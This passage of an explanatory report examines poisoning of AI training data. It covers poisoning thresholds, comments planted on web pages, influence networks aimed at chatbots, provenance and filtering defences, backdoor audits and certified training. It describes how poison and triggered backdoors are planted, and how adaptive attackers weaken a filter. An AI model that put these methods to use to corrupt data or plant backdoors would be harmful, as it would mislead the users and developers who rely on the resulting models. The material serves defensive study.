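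The 250 poisoned documents in the gibberish experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of 420,000. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain around 12,500. If the attack depends on the amount of poisoned text, the attacker needs about 8,400 comments in the training set and has to try more than six million pages. If it depends on the number of separate encounters with the trigger, 250 short comments might be enough. Souly and colleagues did not test documents as short as a comment, so their results can't show which is correct.

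The two figures also differ in content, since the threshold is for random tokens and the survival rate is for fluent English questions and answers. Random tokens might be less likely to survive filters designed to remove text that isn't natural language.

The poison would certainly do worse against synthetic rewriting, in which a developer has a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed every filter. Gibberish poison survived on 1.2% of the pages, and instructions to repeat a prompt survived on 1.0%. For the attack that makes a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful content survived on 70% of pages, but the trigger, without which the backdoor is useless, survived on only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived on 65.3%.

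The threshold of 250 documents applies to a kind of poison that rewriting almost eliminates. Claims do survive rewriting, but nobody has measured a comparable threshold for them, and their effect mostly faded after post-training in Graf and colleagues' larger models. The prose that Hu and colleagues used is more worrying because it reads like ordinary documentation. However, it needed far more than 250 documents, and they did not test it against rewriting, which might garble the exact web address or trigger.

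### Attempts in the wild

Carlini and colleagues found no sign in 2022 that anyone had used expired domains to poison a dataset. Since then the best-documented suspect has been the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a count of 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was aimed mainly at AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

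Much of the evidence that the Pravda network can influence chatbots concerns live search. Many chatbots look up web pages while answering a question, so a false page can mislead them even if it was never in their training data. In March 2025, Meduza (2025) reported a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of responses. NewsGuard described the target as the data that chatbots retrieve. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish firm CheckFirst, also found chatbots citing Pravda sites. A chatbot's operator can stop this by blocking the sites.

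Evidence about training is harder to get, because outsiders rarely know what a developer trained on. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab searched Common Crawl and found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article to see whether the model could supply the rest.

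The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, which spread a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model could not reproduce text from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Glassbridge, a Chinese-linked network, mostly failed because its pages, like advertisements, load their text with code that the crawler doesn't run, so the archive contains the pages without their text.

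DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT result supports this in that a state broadcaster's falsehood got into a major model's training data and the model memorized it. It doesn't show that the model treats the story as true or would repeat it to someone who asked about Ukraine. RT also publishes for human readers, so the article may not have been an attempt at poisoning. The test was uninformative about the Pravda network because the model's training data ended in December 2023 and most Pravda pages are newer. The Doppelgänger result doesn't prove that Meta filtered those pages out, because models train on much text that they can't recite.

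DFRLab also cites the 250-document result as a reason for alarm, but comparing that result with Pravda is misleading, even though Pravda has placed many times that number of pages in the archive. Souly and colleagues planted a response to a trigger that appeared nowhere else, whereas an article about the war in Ukraine competes with everything else about the war in the model's training data.

That competition is weakest in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces state-controlled news outlets through FineWeb, a large training corpus made from Common Crawl, and finds that they supply up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Most of this is presumably ordinary state journalism, not deliberate poisoning. But for slanted claims, the share of the data probably matters more than the number of documents, and a government that publishes much of the text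 in a language already has a large share without planting documents.

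## What proof of origin, filtering and certified training can guarantee

A developer may be able to show that a document hasn't been altered, who published it, and how it reached the dataset, but none of this shows that the document is harmless to train on. For example, an article from a state-controlled outlet can enter a training set exactly as published, with an accurate record of its source, and still be propaganda.

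A record of origin kept for a whole web page can't show who wrote each part of it. Suppose a stranger posts a poisoned comment under an article on a respected newspaper's site, and a crawler then stores the page. The hash of the stored copy matches, and the crawl records correctly show that the page came from the newspaper's site and when it was collected, but they don't show that someone outside the newspaper wrote the comment.

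A digital signature proves who issued a statement, which helps assign blame, but a false story signed by its publisher passes the same checks as a true one.

A provenance record that identifies a publisher only by its domain can be correct and still mislead, because the entry looks the same after the domain lapses and someone else buys it. Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers have bought the old domains of defunct banks and of software libraries to exploit the trust that people and programs still placed in them.

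### Signed records and public logs

A signed origin record can solve the problem of the lapsed domain. The publisher creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and makes the other public. For each file, it computes a hash, adds a statement such as the author and date, and signs the two together with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key made that statement about that exact file. A stranger who buys the domain doesn't get the secret key, so a developer who requires the original publisher's signature would reject the stranger's files. But the signature won't expose the hostile comment if the newspaper's server automatically signs every page it sends.

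Carlini and colleagues proposed a public log of what each dataset contains. Users currently have to trust that a publisher gives everyone the same list of links and captions. If an intruder has secretly broken into the publisher's systems, one company might get a poisoned list while most users get the real one.

The proposal copies a system that already protects websites. A browser relies on a certificate to confirm that it has reached a server authorized to use a domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and an authority that makes a mistake or is hacked may issue one to an impostor. Authorities therefore enter certificates in public logs that can't be altered without detection. A domain's owner can check the logs for certificates they never requested.

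For a link-list dataset, each log entry would contain an address, its caption and the hash of the image. Users could compare the list they received with the log, so an intruder could not target a single user without leaving evidence. Over time, people could also use the log to find and remove wrong captions and lapsed domains. Carlini and colleagues suggest similar logs for snapshots and for download tools, because a compromised tool could add poison after every other check.

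Like a hash check, the log would not catch poison already on the page when the publisher made the entry. But someone who later found a poisoned page could use the log to look up which dataset releases included it. They could trace the poison to particular models only if developers named the releases they used.

### What exists in practice

The Content Credentials standard, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), is a working system of signed origin records. Each record, called a credential, is bound to a picture, video or document. According to C2PA's explainer, it can state when and where someone made the file, what tools they used, and whether they allow its use for AI training. Software can verify that nobody has tampered with the record and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, but it does not check whether the record is true.

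A credential's history may also have gaps. If someone edits a file without updating its record, a later signer can attach a new credential, and C2PA (2025) says that users can still trust the file based on their trust in that signer. This is reasonable for a news photograph that passed through an old editing program, but for training data, the unrecorded edit could be the one that introduced the poison.

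Content Credentials verify individual files, but they probably cover little of the open web. Adoption of the standard is meant to be "opt-in", and ordinary web pages and forum posts have no credentials. A developer who kept only files with credentials would presumably discard nearly all the text that language models train on.

Government guidance asks organizations to do some of this checking themselves. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the cybersecurity agency CISA, announced *AI Data Security*, joint guidance from CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. It encouraged defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. The recommendations include tracking provenance and using digital signatures to verify trusted revisions, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security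 Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025). These signatures mostly help verify data that an organization already holds or gets from a known supplier, and do little to verify web pages written by strangers.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has audited the sources and licenses of more than 1,800 text datasets. Its audits help developers find out where a dataset came from and whether they may use it. But the audits describe whole datasets without verifying their contents, so a dataset with an accurate license could still contain a page that somebody changed.

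The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. This rule reduces the secrecy that NIST complained of, and it applies even to developers who would not volunteer the information. For scraped data, companies use the official template to list the domains that supplied the most content, so a small site that an attacker has bought may not appear. Even if it did, the summary wouldn't show which version of its pages the company used.

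### Filters built against poison

To find out whether a document is harmful, a developer has to examine its contents. Ordinary quality filters do this poorly because they score whole pages, and a short comment hardly changes the score of a long article. Graf and colleagues suggest three improvements but tested none of them.

One option is to treat comments separately from the rest of the page, by deleting them or filtering them more strictly. This looks the most practical, since WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages found to contain comments, and software can learn to recognize its standard layout. But deleting all comments would also remove useful discussion, and stricter filters would still have to recognize well-written false claims.

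Developers could also flag or give less weight to pages that let people post without an account. That would catch the simplest attacks, but an attacker can open accounts. The last suggestion is to compare crawls over time and flag pages with new comments. Most new comments are harmless, so this is better for choosing which pages to inspect than for deciding what to remove. None of the three suggestions would stop an attacker who owns the page.

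Like *AI Data Security*, Carlini and colleagues raise the possibility of relying on agreement among websites, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many of them. An attacker would then have to poison many sites instead of one. This might work for pictures of famous landmarks, but it would discard anything published on only one site, including most original writing. It may also favor attackers who publish the same material in many places. The Pravda network does this across many sites, and a program that posts comments can repeat a claim across thousands of pages. A filter would need to know which sites are independent of one another, which domain names alone don't reveal.

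Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, built and tested a filter for poisoned image-text data. They reason that a few poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, so the examples probably have something in common. An attacker can make each example look normal, but hiding what the examples share may weaken the attack.

The filter uses existing models to convert the pictures and captions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar items. For each example, it finds the ten most similar pictures and the ten most similar captions, and checks whether the two groups agree. A picture that resembles photographs of dogs looks suspicious if its caption resembles captions about cats. The filter also measures how often phrases recur in the dataset and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its picture's neighbors better.

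These comparisons produce six measurements, which TraceGuard combines into five rankings. It flags examples in the top 10% of several rankings, because a harmless but unusual example may stand out in only one. It then uses phrases the flagged examples share to find similar ones and to clear any that don't fit the pattern. The developer doesn't have to guess how much poison there is, because the filter determines how much to remove.

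Across 19 attack setups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed an average of 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the data TraceGuard had filtered, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 setups, although one attack had barely worked even without the filter.

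A high removal rate doesn't always stop the attack. In one setup, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, yet the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. We would expect this if success depends on how many poisoned examples remain rather than how many the filter caught. Suppose a text filter also removed 98.4% of poison, and an attack needed 250 documents to get through. The attacker would have to supply about 16,000, which takes more effort, but a program could still produce them.

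The tests also give reasons to doubt that TraceGuard would do as well on web-scale data. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison in one attack, the filter missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. Carlini and colleagues' attack on LAION-400M needed a rate of only 0.00025%. On datasets with no poison, TraceGuard still removed 5–10% of the examples when they came from one source and 20% when they came from several. A web crawl mixes many sources, and 20% of LAION-400M is about 80 million pictures. Li and colleagues measured the filter's running time on up to about 600,000 examples.

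They also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked. Some attacks became much weaker when the attacker tried to hide the shared pattern, as the theory predicts. In one case, though, adapting to the filter cut its detection rate to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate from 1.6% to 16.5%.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that poison in fine-tuning data could survive all 11 data-level defences tested, and recommends also auditing the trained model.

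Auditing a large model is difficult too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year US intelligence research program to detect backdoors in finished models. Statistical checks of a model's parameters were fast but much less effective on large models. Working backwards to find the trigger was more successful but needed far more computing. The report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. It also says that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean.

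### Certified training

Certified defences limit the effect that a given number of poisoned examples can have, wherever the attacker puts them, without trying to find them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a certified defence for models that sort inputs into categories, such as pictures into cats and dogs.

The developer divides the training examples into separate parts. A fixed rule assigns each example based only on its content, so adding a new example can't move any of the others. The developer then trains one model on each part, using a procedure that always gives the same result from the same data. To classify a new picture, each model classifies it separately, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

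An inserted example ends up in one part and can therefore affect only one model. In the worst case, it makes that model switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. Ignoring ties, the number of insertions that a prediction can withstand is:

certified number = (votes for winner − votes for runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If 800 of 1,000 models vote "cat" and 200 vote "dog", the lead is 600, and 300 insertions cannot make "dog" overtake "cat". To certify an answer against 250 insertions, the lead must be at least 500, or 501 if the runner-up wins ties. That requires at least 500 models if they all agree, and about 835 if only 80% agree.

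Changing an existing example counts as removing one and inserting another, so it may affect two models. This matters for split-view poisoning, where the attacker swaps the picture behind an old link. A developer could probably limit each swap to one model by assigning pictures to models by web address, which the attacker can't change.

The guarantee costs accuracy because each model sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions against which they could certify correct answers for at least half of the test images:

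| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | none |

Digits are so easy that a model can learn something from 20 examples. On photographs, adding more models weakened the guarantee, because the models became so inaccurate that they rarely made the same prediction.

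### Why a single language model gets no such guarantee

The proof depends on keeping a poisoned example out of the training data of most of the voting models. A single large language model has no vote margin to measure, and every document in its training data can influence its parameters.

Splitting the data among many language models would be possible but would give up what makes large models useful. NIST's example is a 520-billion-parameter model with 11 trillion tokens of training data. Dividing those tokens among 500 models would give each one 22 billion, enough for about 1.1 billion parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Training all 500 would take far less computing than training the large model, but none of them could do what the large model does, and a vote among them is unlikely to make up the difference.

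Voting is also harder when models generate text. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain that models may agree on the substance of an answer but word it differently, which splits their votes. The models could instead vote on one token at a time, but a changed token affects everything after it, so the guarantee for a whole answer is only as strong as the weakest guarantee for any of its tokens. All the models must also finish voting on each token before any can start on the next.

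Researchers have been trying to get stronger guarantees from fewer models. Levine and Feizi's method assumes that one bad example is enough to change a model's vote, although most models can probably withstand more. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changes each model can withstand, then finds the fewest changes an attacker would need to overturn the overall vote. On CIFAR-10, 10 models were certified against up to 26.5% more changes than 1,000 models were under Levine and Feizi's assumption.

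This suggests that the need for hundreds of models comes partly from the method of proof. However, the result covers only attackers who change the labels on training examples, and raw web text has no labels to change. The exact calculation also applies to infinitely wide neural networks, a mathematical idealization. Two methods from 2025 could in principle supply the same information about each model. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, one is practical only for datasets of a few hundred examples, and the other gives bounds that become useless after a few steps of training.

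Ghitu and Wicker have come closest to certifying a language model. They distinguish between guaranteeing that an answer won't change at all and guaranteeing that an attacker can't make the model give a particular harmful answer, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia. The second guarantee is easier to give because it allows harmless changes in wording.

In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts, fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each, and had the models vote on which tool to use. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the result, which is about the most that a vote among 500 models can guarantee. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running the models one after another on a single graphics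 processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, though running them in parallel would remove most of the delay.

Guarantees for free text were much weaker. With 20 models trained on human preferences, the basic voting method could certify only about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token on average against nine. In practice, the vote did better than its guarantee. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data using a known attack, the attack's success rate fell from as much as 48.9% with a single model to below 6% with the vote.

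These certificates cover only post-training data, and Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. In the tool-use test, all 500 models were copies of the same pre-trained model. If poisoned web data had planted a backdoor in that model, every copy would have started with it, and adding more models to the vote would not have helped.
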